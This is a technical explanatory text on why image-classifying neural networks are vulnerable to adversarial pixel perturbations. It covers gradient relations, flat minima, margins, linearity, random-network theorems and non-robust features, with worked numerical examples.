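Training changes weights and attacks change pixels, but the first layer multiplies the two together, so their gradients are closely related. Pick one number that the network computes, such as an entry of the representation or a score. Let g be the vector of its derivatives with respect to the entries of W₁x, which backpropagation produces on its way back to the first layer. Then

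input gradient: ∇ₓ = W₁ᵀg

gradient for the first layer's weights: ∇W₁ = gxᵀ.

The second expression is a table in which each entry is one entry of g times one pixel value, so its Frobenius norm is ‖g‖ · ‖x‖. Putting the two together gives an inequality that Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, use as their starting point:

‖∇ₓ‖ ≤ ‖W₁‖op · ‖∇W₁‖F / ‖x‖.

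For the first entry of the representation in the example, g is (1, −1). The input gradient is (5, −5), with length 7.07. The weight gradient is [[1, 1], [−1, −1]], with norm 2, and the right-hand side is 5 × 2 / 1.41 = 7.07, so the bound is tight. For the second entry, g is (1, 1). The weight gradient again has norm 2 and the bound is still 7.07, but the input gradient is (1, 1), with length 1.41. Two outputs can thus be equally sensitive to the weights while one is five times as sensitive to the pixels. Although a small weight gradient limits the input gradient, the input gradient can be small even when the weight gradient is large.

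The connection goes beyond sizes. For a given image, any change δ to the pixels has exactly the same effect as changing the first layer's weights by

ΔW₁ = W₁δxᵀ / ‖x‖²,

because multiplying this matrix by x gives back W₁δ. In the example, the perturbation (0.1, −0.1) corresponds to the weight change [[0.25, 0.25], [−0.25, −0.25]]. With these altered weights, the original image (1, 1) produces (1.5, 0.5) at the first layer, just as the perturbed image did with the original weights.

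The equivalent weight change is also small when the perturbation is small relative to the image, because its norm is at most ‖W₁‖op · ‖δ‖ / ‖x‖. A CIFAR-10 image with pixel values around 0.5 has a norm of about 28, and the largest perturbation within the 8/255 limit has a norm of 1.74, so the weight change is at most about 6% of ‖W₁‖op.

So if no small weight change could alter a network's output for some image, no small pixel change could either. But the weight change that matches a pixel change depends on the image, so an attacker can in effect choose a new one for each photograph, whereas a real change to the weights affects every photograph at once. Convolutional layers also apply the same weights at every position. ΔW₁ generally doesn't have that repeating pattern, so there may be no change to the shared weights that reproduces the perturbation exactly. Ma and Ying nevertheless include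 convolutional networks in their framework and use one in their experiments.

### What training leaves alone

Standard training moves the weights against the parameter gradient of the loss, but nothing in that procedure directly limits J. The form of the weight gradient, gxᵀ, shows how training can leave a sensitivity unchanged.

Suppose the two pixels are equal in every training image for the two-pixel network, as they are in (1, 1). Then the two columns of gxᵀ are also equal, and each update changes both columns of W₁ by the same amount. The columns differ by (5, −5), which makes the first layer very sensitive to the perturbation (0.1, −0.1). Training never changes this difference, because no training image varies in the direction of that perturbation. Real photographs vary at least slightly in most directions, so training has some effect on the sensitivity in those directions, but the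 effect is weak where the variation is small.

The loss can also give a misleading impression of J. If the example has two classes, a and b, with final weight vectors w_a = (0, 3) and w_b = (4, 0), the representation (0, 2) scores 6 for a and 0 for b. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (Opazo, 2026) gives the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the representation as Wᵀ(p − e_y), where the rows of W are the class weight vectors, p is the vector of predicted probabilities and e_y has a 1 for the correct class and zeros elsewhere. When there are two classes and a is correct, this gradient is p_b(w_b − w_a).

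The gradient thus contains the probability of the wrong class as a factor, and here that probability is 0.25%. The margin between the two scores has an input gradient of length 28.6, but the loss has one of only 0.07. Doubling both final weight vectors raises the scores to 12 and 0 and makes the loss gradient another 200 times smaller. Yet the representation, J and the set of perturbations that change the label are all exactly the same as before. A confident network can therefore have a nearly flat loss around an image and still have a very sensitive representation. (The vanishing gradient can also make gradient-based attacks fail, one form of gradient masking.)

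Simon-Gabriel and colleagues saw something similar during training. When they kept training after the training loss had reached its minimum, test accuracy sometimes improved, but robustness fell sharply. They attribute the drop in robustness to a considerable increase in the gradients. The gradients also differed strikingly between training images and test images, and they suggest that away from the training images, networks may fall back towards the gradients they had before training.

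### Do flat minima make networks robust?

A minimum is a setting of the weights at which no small change lowers the training loss. It is flat if the loss rises only slowly as the weights move away from it. Many researchers have suspected that networks at flat minima are robust, and the link between pixel changes and weight changes makes this plausible.

Ma and Ying prove the suspected link for networks that fit every training value exactly under a squared loss. At such a minimum, the total curvature of the loss equals the average squared length of the output's parameter gradient. The first-layer inequality then bounds the average squared length of the input gradient by the total curvature times ‖W₁‖op² / ‖x‖², where ‖x‖ is the smallest input norm in the training set. A flatter minimum therefore gives a smaller upper bound on the network's sensitivity to pixels.

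They also explain why training tends to find flat minima. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual training method, updates the weights after each small batch of images. Suppose a single weight is at distance u from a minimum, and the output changes by a for each unit of the weight. The loss is ½a²u² and its gradient is a²u, so a step with learning rate η leaves the weight at u(1 − ηa²). If a² is greater than 2/η, the step overshoots and leaves the weight farther from the minimum than before. SGD therefore can't settle at minima that are too steep for its learning rate. Ma and Ying prove a version for whole networks, in which the mean square of the output's derivative with respect to each weight can be at most 2/η.

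This guarantee is weak, because with a learning rate of 0.1 and a million weights, the squares can still add up to 20 million. Ma and Ying's experiments are more persuasive. They trained a fully connected network on Fashion-MNIST and a convolutional VGG-11 on CIFAR-10 with a range of learning rates and batch sizes. The solutions with small parameter gradients also had small input gradients, and high learning rates and small batches tended to produce both. The bound could have become useless if the norm of the fully connected network's first layer had grown without limit, but the norm rose from 1.03 to 2.26 in 20,000 updates and then barely changed. These experiments compare gradients at training images, and the paper's theorem on robustness covers only perturbations close to training images. If test images behave as differently as Simon-Gabriel and colleagues report, we can't infer much about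 new photographs from either result.

The best evidence that flatness can improve robust accuracy comes from adversarially trained networks. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) tracked a ResNet-18 through 200 epochs of adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Robust accuracy on test images peaked at epoch 103. By the end of training, robust accuracy was 84% on the training images but only 43% on the test images, and the loss minimum became steadily sharper as this gap grew.

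The paper's proposed remedy is adversarial weight perturbation. For each batch, the method first finds harmful changes to the images, as in ordinary adversarial training. It then finds the change to the weights that most raises the loss on those altered images, limiting the change in each layer to a small fraction of that layer's norm. It computes the update with the changed weights, then removes the weight change. This pushes training towards weights that still perform well when changed slightly, and it adds about 8% to the training time.

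Robust accuracy improved in nearly every comparison the paper reports. On the ResNet-18, the best robust accuracy at any point in training rose from 52.8% to 55.4%. On a larger network under AutoAttack, it rose from 52.6% to 54.0% with ordinary adversarial training and from 53.1% to 56.2% with TRADES. The direction of a change matters for weights much as it does for pixels. Random changes to the weights didn't help, because they had to be about 200 times as large as the chosen ones to make the minimum equally flat, and at that size they interfered with training.

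Even in these experiments, the flattest network was not the most robust. Stopping adversarial training early gave the flattest minimum of the methods compared, but by then the network had learned to resist attacks on only about 60% of the training images. Very large weight perturbations also produced flatter minima with lower robust accuracy. The experiments measured the flatness of the loss on attacked images, in networks already trained to resist attacks, so they don't show that a flat minimum of the ordinary loss would make a standard network robust.

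Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, tested that more general idea. They worked with the weights of the final layer, where sharpness has a simple formula:

sharpness = ‖w‖² · Σⱼ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) · ‖h‖².

Here ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared final weights and pⱼ is the predicted probability of class j. The middle factor is near zero whenever one class has a predicted probability near 1. In the two-pixel example the sharpness is 0.49, and doubling the final weights lowers it to 0.005 without changing any predicted class. At the representation (1.5, 2), where the two classes tie, the sharpness is 78.

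Walter and colleagues used the same kind of rescaling to make a trained ResNet-18 flatter or sharper without retraining it. They multiplied the final weights by factors from 0.25 to 50 and measured the loss along the path of a weak attack. At high factors, the loss barely changed for most of the path, then rose sharply at a point that differed from image to image. The flatter network's loss is more stable up to that point. But multiplying every score by the same number doesn't change which score is highest, so the rescaling doesn't protect against a change of label.

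Walter and colleagues then measured sharpness after each step of a PGD attack at 8/255. It rose to a peak and then fell almost to zero, while the loss became very high. The peak marks the boundary between classes, where the network is least certain. Past it, the attack reaches wide, flat regions where the network is confidently wrong, which they call the "Uncanny Valley". Low sharpness at an image can therefore mean either that the network is confident and right or that an attack has succeeded. The researchers conclude that flatness gives only local robustness, and that useful measures would have to separate the classifier's confidence from the sensitivity of the layers before it.

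Their theory also included a formula for how large a perturbation a flat network can tolerate, but Opazo shows that it is wrong. The derivation drops the first-order term by wrongly treating the gradient for each image as zero at a minimum. Training makes only the average gradient zero, and the gradients for individual images can be nonzero and cancel out. In Opazo's counterexample, three copies of the same input have the labels 1, 1 and 0, so the best possible classifier gives class 1 a probability of two thirds. Moving the input from 1 to 0.99 then raises the loss for a class-1 example over 210 times as much as the formula allows.

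The missing term is large in trained networks too. Opazo took five ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 and moved the representations of 2,048 test images by 0.1% of their length, in the direction that raises the loss fastest. The missing term was typically about ten times the main term that the formula keeps. Opazo also notes that adding the same vector to every class's final weights changes no prediction, yet can make the sharpness measure arbitrarily large. The corrected formula limits the loss for a given shift of the representation, but extending this limit to pixel changes still requires a bound on how far the earlier layers can stretch a perturbation, which flatness at the last layer can't provide. Opazo's criticism doesn't affect the measurements of Walter and colleagues, which don't depend on the formula.

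A minimum that is flat on training images may not even be flat on test images. *Incorruptible Neural Networks* (2026) compared CIFAR-100 networks trained with random weight changes to networks trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, which uses weight changes chosen to increase the loss. One of the randomly perturbed networks had a flatter minimum on the training images than all of the sharpness-aware networks, but two of the sharpness-aware networks had flatter minima than it did on the test images. The study didn't test attacks on the pixels, but if flatness on training images doesn't predict flatness on new images, it probably can't reliably predict robustness on them either.

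Together, these studies support flatness as an aid to adversarial training, but they give little reason to expect robustness from flatness alone. A network can lower the curvature of its loss by becoming more confident, without reducing J.

### When a shift changes the class

A shift in the representation matters for the label only if it closes the gap between two scores. Let m be the margin of class a over class b, so that m = ⟨w_a − w_b, h⟩. The label can change to b only when the shift lowers this value to zero or below:

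−⟨w_a − w_b, Δh⟩ ≥ m.

The left-hand side can't exceed ‖w_a − w_b‖ · ‖Δh‖, so the length of the shift must be at least

‖Δh‖ ≥ m / ‖w_a − w_b‖.

In the example, w_a − w_b is (−4, 3), which has length 5, and the margin is 6, so the representation must move by at least 6/5 = 1.2. A shift of the minimum length is enough only if it points in the direction of w_b − w_a.

| Change to the pixels | Representation | Score for a | Score for b | Length of shift |
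|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 2) | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.1, 0.1) | (0, 2.2) | 6.6 | 0 | 0.2 |
| (0.1, −0.1) | (1, 2) | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| (0.15, −0.15) | (1.5, 2) | 6 | 6 | 1.5 |
| (0.2, −0.2) | (2, 2) | 6 | 8 | 2 |

Raising both pixels increases the network's confidence in class a. Moving them in opposite directions leads to a tie, but only after a shift of 1.5, because the direction that J stretches most isn't quite the direction that favours class b. An attacker who cares only about the label would move against the input gradient of the margin, Jᵀ(w_a − w_b) = (−17, 23), reaching the tie with a perturbation of ℓ2 length 0.210, slightly less than the 0.212 of (0.15, −0.15). Changing the label with the smallest perturbation is therefore a different goal from shifting the representation as far as possible, which helps to explain why the copying attack of Sabour and colleagues disturbed the representation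 more than an ordinary label attack did.

The margin condition and the layer norms together give a lower bound on the size of a perturbation that can change the label. The representation must move by at least 1.2, and the network can stretch a perturbation by a factor of at most 7.07, so the perturbation must have a length of at least 1.2/7.07, or about 0.17. The true minimum is 0.21. In a deep network, the product of the norms can be so large that this lower bound is close to zero, so methods for certifying robustness have to find tighter bounds.

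How vulnerable an image is depends on its margin as well as on J. Multiplying every weight in W₂ by ten makes both J and the margin ten times as large, so the same perturbations change the label as before. To first order, the distance from an image to the boundary is the margin divided by the length of the margin's input gradient, m / ‖Jᵀ(w_a − w_b)‖, and the factor of ten cancels. With more than two classes, each competing class has its own ratio. The runner-up has the smallest margin, but another class's boundary may be closer if its margin is more sensitive to the pixels.

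In the collapsed networks of Su and colleagues, the boundary between two classes runs halfway between their centres. If r is the distance from each centre to the common average, the angle of 96.4 degrees between centres puts them 1.49r apart. An image whose representation starts at one centre therefore changes its label after a shift of about 0.75r towards the other. The loss keeps rising beyond the boundary, so PGD's remaining steps move the representation further into the new class.

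## First explanation: many tiny pixel effects add up

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they behave almost linearly around an image. A linear function of thousands of pixels can change a great deal when every pixel moves slightly in the right direction. Earlier researchers had attributed adversarial examples to extreme non-linearity, supposing that a deep network's output jumps erratically between the training images.

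### One weighted sum of 3,072 pixels

Consider a single unit that computes the weighted sum ⟨w, x⟩ of the 3,072 pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image. A perturbation δ changes this sum by ⟨w, δ⟩. As with FGSM, the worst perturbation within an ℓ∞ budget moves every pixel by the full ε, here in the direction given by the sign of its weight. The total change is

ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + ⋯ + |w₃₀₇₂|) = ε‖w‖₁,

where ‖w‖₁, the ℓ1 norm of w, is the sum of the absolute weights.

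Suppose every weight has size 0.02 and ε is 8/255. Changing one pixel value by ε changes the sum by about 0.0006. Changing all 3,072, with signs chosen so the effects add up, changes it by 3,072 × 0.02 × 8/255, or about 1.93. If the signs were random, the change would average zero, with a standard deviation of √3072 × 0.02 × 8/255, or about 0.035. The chosen signs therefore have about 55 times the effect of typical random ones, which is the √d ratio for a single output.

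If the signs of the weights are random and the pixel values lie around 0.5, the sum is typically about 0.55 in size. A perturbation that moves each pixel by 3% of its range can change the sum by 1.93, about three and a half times its usual size.

Goodfellow and colleagues compare this to accidental steganography, or hiding a message inside a picture by accident. A linear unit responds only to the pattern in the image that lines up with its weights, even if other patterns are much stronger. A faint pattern that matches the weights at every pixel can therefore affect the unit's output more than everything a person sees in the picture.

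### Signs of linearity in trained networks

ReLU is exactly linear on each side of zero, and designers favour it because networks built from nearly linear parts are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues suspected that this near-linearity also makes deep networks vulnerable to perturbations worked out for a linear model.

FGSM tests this idea because it computes one gradient and takes one straight step. On a strongly curved function, that gradient would soon point the wrong way. Goodfellow and colleagues ran FGSM on MNIST with ε = 0.25, which visibly changes the digits but leaves them legible. A linear classifier followed by softmax misclassified 99.9% of the altered digits. A maxout network, which is a deep network built from linear pieces, misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its mistakes. When they moved one digit along the FGSM direction, the ten class scores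 changed in a piecewise linear way, and the wrong answers held over a wide range of ε.

They also tried a much less linear model, a shallow radial basis function (RBF) network, whose units respond strongly only near a particular point in pixel space. It mislabelled 55.4% of the altered digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean test digits. However, RBF networks generalise poorly. When the researchers built deeper models with enough of this kind of non-linearity to resist attacks, the models still made many errors on the training images after training.

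Linearity could also explain why one perturbation often fools several networks. If different networks all resemble the linear classifier that the same data would produce, then a perturbation aligned with the weights of one is roughly aligned with the weights of the others. Goodfellow and colleagues tested the linear classifier and the RBF network on adversarial examples made for the maxout network. When the maxout and linear models both made a mistake, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the maxout and RBF networks. The researchers concede that linearity doesn't account for every shared mistake.

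### Growth with the number of pixels

Goodfellow and colleagues wrote the worst-case change as εmn, for n pixels with an average weight size of m. Ten times as many pixels would let an attacker cause ten times the change only if the weights stayed the same size, and in practice they shrink as the number of inputs grows.

Neural network software usually draws each initial weight at random, with a variance inversely proportional to n, the number of inputs to the weight's unit. This keeps activations about the same size from layer to layer. A typical weight is proportional to 1/√n, so adding up n contributions of that size gives a total proportional to √n. For 3,072 inputs, a variance of 1/n means weights of about 0.018, close to the 0.02 used above. An ImageNet image with 150,528 values has 49 times as many inputs, so the same rule makes the weights seven times smaller.

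| Change in the weighted sum, ε = 8/255 | 3,072 values | 150,528 values |
|---|---|---|
| Weights stay at 0.02, chosen signs | 1.93 | 94 |
| Weights stay at 0.02, random signs | 0.035 | 0.24 |
| Weights shrink as 1/√n, chosen signs | 1.93 | 13.5 |
| Weights shrink as 1/√n, random signs | 0.035 | 0.035 |

If the weights shrink as images get larger, the effect of a chosen perturbation still grows with image size, but the effect of random noise stays the same. So a test with random noise would not reveal that larger images had made the unit more vulnerable.

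Simon-Gabriel and colleagues made this correction and extended it from one unit to deep networks. They assume that each unit's weights have mean zero and a variance of 2 divided by the unit's number of inputs, that different weights are uncorrelated, and that different layers are independent. They also assume that each ReLU is inactive half the time, regardless of the weights. Standard initialisation satisfies the assumptions about the weights by design, and the assumption about ReLUs is usually a good approximation.

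Under these assumptions, the length of each class score's input gradient does not depend on the number of pixels d, and the gradient's entries have a typical size proportional to 1/√d. An ℓ∞ attack of fixed size therefore changes the score in proportion to √d. The same holds for ℓ2 attacks if their size grows with the image to keep the change per pixel constant.

Surprisingly, the size of the gradient doesn't depend on the network's depth or width. In a network with one hidden layer of n units, there are n paths from a given pixel to a given score, one through each hidden unit, and about half of them are active. The two weights along a path have variances 2/d and 2/n, so their product has variance 4/(dn). Summing over the n/2 active paths gives the gradient a variance of 2/d, which doesn't depend on n. A second hidden layer with m units multiplies the number of paths by m, but it also multiplies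 the variance of each path by 2/m and halves the share of active paths, so the total is still 2/d. Convolutional layers give the same result. The theorem doesn't cover residual connections, which let a signal skip layers. Average pooling, which replaces neighbouring activations by their mean, makes the gradients smaller than the theorem predicts.

All of this describes an untrained network. To test whether the law also holds after training, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying neighbouring pixels, and trained convolutional networks with the same number of parameters at each size. Accuracy on clean images was the same at every size, but the networks became more vulnerable as the images grew. The sum of the absolute entries of the loss gradient, which determines how much damage an ℓ∞ attack can do, increased in proportion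 to √d. Adversarial training weakened this trend, and strong enough adversarial training removed it, though by then accuracy on clean images had begun to fall.

### Theorems about networks with random weights

The square-root law describes the slope at an image, but an attack has to move the input some distance from that image, and the slope could change along the way. A series of theorems shows that in networks with random weights, the slope hardly changes.

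In many dimensions, a random weight vector w is almost perpendicular to any given image x, so the weighted sum ⟨w, x⟩ is typically only about ‖w‖ · ‖x‖/√d in size. Moving the image against w changes the sum by ‖w‖ per unit of distance, so a move of about ‖x‖/√d brings the sum to zero, and a longer move flips its sign. For a CIFAR-10 image, ‖x‖/√d is about 0.5, which is also the usual ℓ2 budget.

*Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) proves that random ReLU networks are vulnerable at almost the same distance, as long as each layer is much narrower than the one before. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) drops that condition for networks with one hidden layer. When the input is scaled to have norm √d, the output is at most a constant, independent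 of d, and the input gradient's length is at least a constant. Moving the input a constant distance against the gradient therefore flips the output's sign, provided the gradient doesn't change much on the way.

For a smooth activation function, the gradient changes by order 1/√d per unit of distance, up to logarithmic factors, so the change over a constant distance becomes negligible as d grows. The function may be very complicated over distances comparable to ‖x‖, but adversarial perturbations are never that large. ReLU needs a different proof because its gradient jumps whenever a unit switches on or off. Bubeck and colleagues show that a short move switches only a small share of the units, so the total change in the gradient is small. Their result covers hidden layers of almost any practical width.

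In simulations, Bubeck and colleagues drew 100 random networks of each size and tested each on 100 random inputs. A single gradient step flipped the sign of the output every time in networks with one hidden layer, more than 50 input dimensions and more than 50 hidden units. Networks with up to six hidden layers gave the same result once the inputs and layers were large enough.

*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) proved this for any fixed number of layers. The perturbation again has a length of order ‖x‖/√d, but the constant grows exponentially with depth. The proof splits the change in the gradient into one term per layer and shows that each term is small. The bound on each term depends on the narrowest layer the signal has passed through so far, because a narrow layer limits how many ways the later activations can vary.

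They also show that if depth grows fast enough with the input dimension, a random network computes almost the same output for every input, so it has no adversarial examples. But it also can't distinguish between inputs, so adding depth this way doesn't produce a robust classifier.

Proving this for convolutional networks, which are widely used on images, took longer because their weights repeat across positions, so far fewer of them are independent. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) proved that, with probability at least 95%, one gradient step of constant length flips the output of a random convolutional network. For typical inputs, that length is again of order ‖x‖/√d. The paper notes that this is essentially the shortest possible distance, since flipping even a random linear function requires a step that long.

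A slightly simplified version of their proof, for an attacker who takes many tiny steps, shows exactly where local linearity enters. Suppose that the output at the original image is at most a, and that the input gradient there has a length of at least C. Suppose also that the gradient changes by at most C/3 within a distance of 2a/C. Everywhere in that region, the gradient is then at least 2C/3 long. An attacker who follows it downhill for the full distance lowers the output by at least

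(2a/C) × (2C/3) = 4a/3,

which is more than a, so the sign flips. Most of the work lies in proving that the gradient is stable, and for this Daniely and Mehalel show that a random convolutional layer can't stretch any input by more than a constant factor. Their theorem requires a fixed number of layers that don't widen too much from one to the next, and a smooth activation function. That excludes ReLU itself, although they expect similar methods to work for it.

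These theorems explain why adversarial examples exist and why they are easy to find. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) points out that purely geometric arguments about high-dimensional spaces can show that an error lies near almost every input, but they don't explain why one step of FGSM should reach it. A nearly constant gradient explains this directly.

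### A comparison with the optimal classifier

Gao, Lu and colleagues (2026) compare a network's robustness with that of the best possible classifier for the same data, instead of comparing chosen and random perturbations to one network. In *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility in neural networks*, they find that the network can be as little as 1/√d times as robust as that classifier.

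Their simplest case uses d random vectors in a space of d pixels. Each of the 2ᵈ artificial images is made by adding or subtracting every vector, and its class is the sign given to the last one. Any two images from different classes are at least a constant times √d apart, so a classifier that assigns each input the class of the nearest image could withstand any perturbation smaller than half that distance.

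A linear network that outputs exactly +1 or −1 for the right class on every image does far worse. Its score must not change when any of the other d − 1 signs flips, so its weights must be perpendicular to all of those vectors. This means it can use only the part of the last vector that is perpendicular to the others. The whole vector is about √d long, but this part is typically only about 1 long, so a perturbation of roughly that length is enough to change the label. Gao and colleagues call this feature compression, because the network reduces the large difference between the classes to its small component along one direction.

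*Feature Compression May Be the Root Cause of Adversarial Fragility in Neural Network Classifiers* (2026), a shorter account by the same authors, tests the prediction on ten networks trained on such data with d = 12. It measures what fraction of the full class difference an attacker had to cover. In nine networks, the measured fraction was within about 0.04 of the predicted one. In the tenth, it was 0.78 instead of 0.07, but that network did not meet the condition under which the prediction applies.

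For non-linear networks, the result applies directly only to nearby inputs. To give one input the same two class scores as a nearby input, an attacker needs only the part of the difference between the inputs that lies in the plane spanned by the two scores' gradients. If the difference has no special relation to that plane, this part would be about √(2/3072), or 2.6%, of the full length in 3,072 dimensions. Extending the result to two distant images is less certain than the linear theorem because it requires assuming that the gradients have similar lengths along the direct path and the attacker's path.

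Some of the same researchers had already connected compression with fragility in *Trust but Verify* (2019), which observes that an MNIST classifier reduces 784 pixel values to ten scores. If the classifier were linear, random noise would on average have only 10/784 of its squared length in the directions that affect the scores. An attacker who used only those directions could shift the scores by the same amount with a perturbation about nine times shorter.

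In a University of Iowa (2026) news release, Lu says the result shows that fragility isn't only due to non-robust features in the training data. The two explanations may be closer than that suggests, because the compressed direction fits the usual meaning of a non-robust feature. It predicts the class perfectly on the artificial images, and a small perturbation can reverse it. The artificial data also mix the sign that gives the class with d − 1 irrelevant signs of equal strength, and it is unclear how closely photographs resemble this.

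### Linear classifiers can be robust

Whether a label will change depends on both the worst-case change ε‖w‖₁ and the margin, which is the distance of the weighted sum from the decision boundary. For example, a classifier could separate bright images, with an average pixel value of 0.7, from dark ones, with an average of 0.3, by giving every pixel a weight of +0.02 and placing the boundary at an average of 0.5. Each image's margin is then 3,072 × 0.02 × 0.2, or about 12.3. The worst perturbation still changes the sum by 1.93, but that is only 16% of the margin. Adding pixels doesn't help the attacker, because the margin and the worst-case change grow at the same rate.

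High dimension and linearity are therefore not enough to make a classifier fragile. Fawzi (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, found that the limit on a linear classifier's robustness depends on how distinguishable the classes are. If they are hard to distinguish by the paper's measure, no linear classifier is robust, even if it is accurate. A linear classifier can also be more fragile than the data require. *Adversarial Risk Bounds for Neural Networks through Sparsity based Compression* (2019) summarises a result that tilting the boundary can increase vulnerability, and that accuracy does not limit the increase.

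A large slope isn't necessary for adversarial examples either, since a small one is enough when the decision boundary is close. Sutton and colleagues describe simple systems in which adversarial examples arise despite a small Jacobian.

The linear explanation can still depend on the weights a model learns from real images. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression, which is a linear classifier, to distinguish handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of clean digits and 99% of digits altered by FGSM at ε = 0.25. FGSM finds the exact worst-case perturbation for a linear model, so non-linearity played no part. The perturbation follows the signs of the weights, and to a person it doesn't look like anything that would turn a 3 into a 7. The linearity argument doesn't fully explain this result, because it doesn't cover why training produced weights like these instead of ones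 more like the brightness classifier's.

### From random to trained networks

The theorems about random networks have a similar gap. A random network's output for an image is set by chance, but training pushes the scores of different classes apart, which could increase the margin faster than the gradient. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks stay as close to linear as random ones.

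Simon-Gabriel and colleagues filled part of this gap by measuring trained networks, in which the square-root growth persisted. The difference they found between gradients on training images and on test images also increased with √d, which fits their suggestion that networks return towards their initial behaviour on new images. If so, the theorems may describe new images better than training images.

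Trained networks may also be less linear than this explanation assumes. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, developed an algorithm that finds every point on the straight line between two inputs where a ReLU network switches from one linear formula to another. They used it to reject, for several networks, the assumption that an image and its adversarial version lie on the same linear piece.

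That rules out exact linearity, but the explanation needs only a roughly constant gradient. Proofs for random ReLU networks show that a line can cross many linear pieces whose slopes hardly differ. The success of one-step attacks suggests that the gradient also stays roughly constant in trained networks. So does the finding by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues that one-step and multi-step adversarial training gave nearly the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability, though their attacks were very small, limited to 0.5% of the pixel range. The linear approximation gets worse over longer distances, as the copying attack showed.

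Sotoudeh and Thakur also found that networks trained with DiffAI, a method for making networks provably robust, were much more linear in practice than ordinary ones. This counts against the idea that networks are vulnerable simply because they are too linear. Bartlett and colleagues likewise mention a training method that keeps networks nearly linear around each image while making them resistant to single-step attacks. A linear function can be very flat. Small input changes produce large shifts when the slope is steep, and linearity helps an attacker by keeping that slope steady as the input changes.

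### More pixels also carry more signal

A larger photograph contains at least as much information about its subject as a smaller one, so it seems odd that the larger one is easier to attack. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues agree that higher resolution should help, so they attribute the vulnerability to the classifiers rather than the images.

The enlarged CIFAR-10 images show how an attack's effect can grow while the classifier's response to natural images stays the same. Doubling the side of an image turns each pixel into four identical copies. Under the usual initialisation, each copy gets a weight half as large as before, with a random sign. In a natural image, the four copies always change together, so their contributions partly cancel and typically add up to √4 × ½ = 1 times the original effect. An attacker can change each copy separately to match the sign of its weight, so the worst-case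 effect is 4 × ½ = 2 times the original.

Giving each copy a quarter of the original weight, with the same sign, would avoid this. The network would respond to natural images exactly as before, and the worst-case change would also stay the same. But standard training leaves the random differences between the copies' weights in place, as it did in the two-pixel network whose pixels were always equal. That would explain why the square-root law still held after training in these experiments, although the argument applies only loosely to convolutional layers, which share their weights.

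Adversarial training does penalise those differences, and it removed the disadvantage of extra pixels. Networks trained this way reached about the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability at every image size, as if they had first shrunk the images back to 32 pixels per side. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues then used about 80,000 ImageNet pictures in 12 broad classes, which contain real detail at their full resolution of 256 pixels per side. Vulnerability still tended to rise with the number of pixels, but adversarially trained networks reached a much better trade-off on the full-size pictures than on reduced versions.

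## Second explanation: the network relies on faint patterns that predict the class

The linear explanation doesn't explain why training produces weights that respond so strongly to patterns people can't see. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that these patterns help predict the class. Standard training rewards only accuracy, so a network uses any pattern that improves it, however faint. Suppose photographs of cats tend to contain a faint texture that photographs of dogs lack. An attacker who adds this texture to a photograph of a dog moves its representation towards those of cat photographs, because the network has correctly learned that the texture is evidence of a cat.

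### Useful features and robust features

Ilyas and colleagues give their definitions for two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled so that its mean over all images is 0 and its variance is 1. It is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if it agrees with the label on average:

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ.

It is γ-robustly useful if it still agrees with the label after the worst allowed perturbation of every image:

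E[ min over δ in S of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ.

A useful, non-robust feature passes the first test with ρ clearly above zero and fails the second even for γ = 0. In a neural network, the features used to make the final decision are the entries of the penultimate representation.

In the earlier example of bright and dark images, average brightness is a robust feature. With averages of exactly 0.7 and 0.3, the scaled feature is always +1 or −1, so ρ is 1. A perturbation of 8/255 can shift the average by at most 0.031, so γ is 0.84.

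Now suppose the classes differ only in a fixed pattern of plus and minus signs across the 3,072 pixel values. In one class, each value is shifted by 0.005 in the direction of its sign, and in the other class, by the same amount in the opposite direction. Each value also varies randomly with a standard deviation of 0.1, so you can infer almost nothing about the class from a single value. But multiplying each value by its sign and adding the results gives a signal of 3,072 × 0.005, or 15.4, and noise with a standard deviation of √3072 × 0.1, or 5.5. The sign of this sum gives the correct class for 99.7% of images.

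On the scale used in the definitions, ρ is 0.94. But a perturbation of only 0.01 per value turns one class's pattern into the other's, and at 8/255 the average agreement with the label falls to about −5. As in the linear explanation, the attack works because tiny pixel effects add up, but here the weights are useful for predicting the class, since a network that ignored the pattern could only guess.

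### When the most accurate classifier is fragile

Ilyas and colleagues also analyse two normally distributed classes with opposite means, μ and −μ, and the same covariance Σ. The most accurate classifier is linear, with weights Σ⁻¹μ. It therefore gives large weights to directions in which the images vary little, even if the classes differ only slightly there.

For example, take images with two independent pixels. The first averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.1, so it is equally informative. A classifier that uses only the first pixel is right 84% of the time, and moving the average image of either class to the decision boundary takes a perturbation of length 1. The best classifier uses both pixels, with weights of 1 and 10. It is right 92% of the time, but a perturbation of length 0.20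 is enough to move the average image to the boundary.

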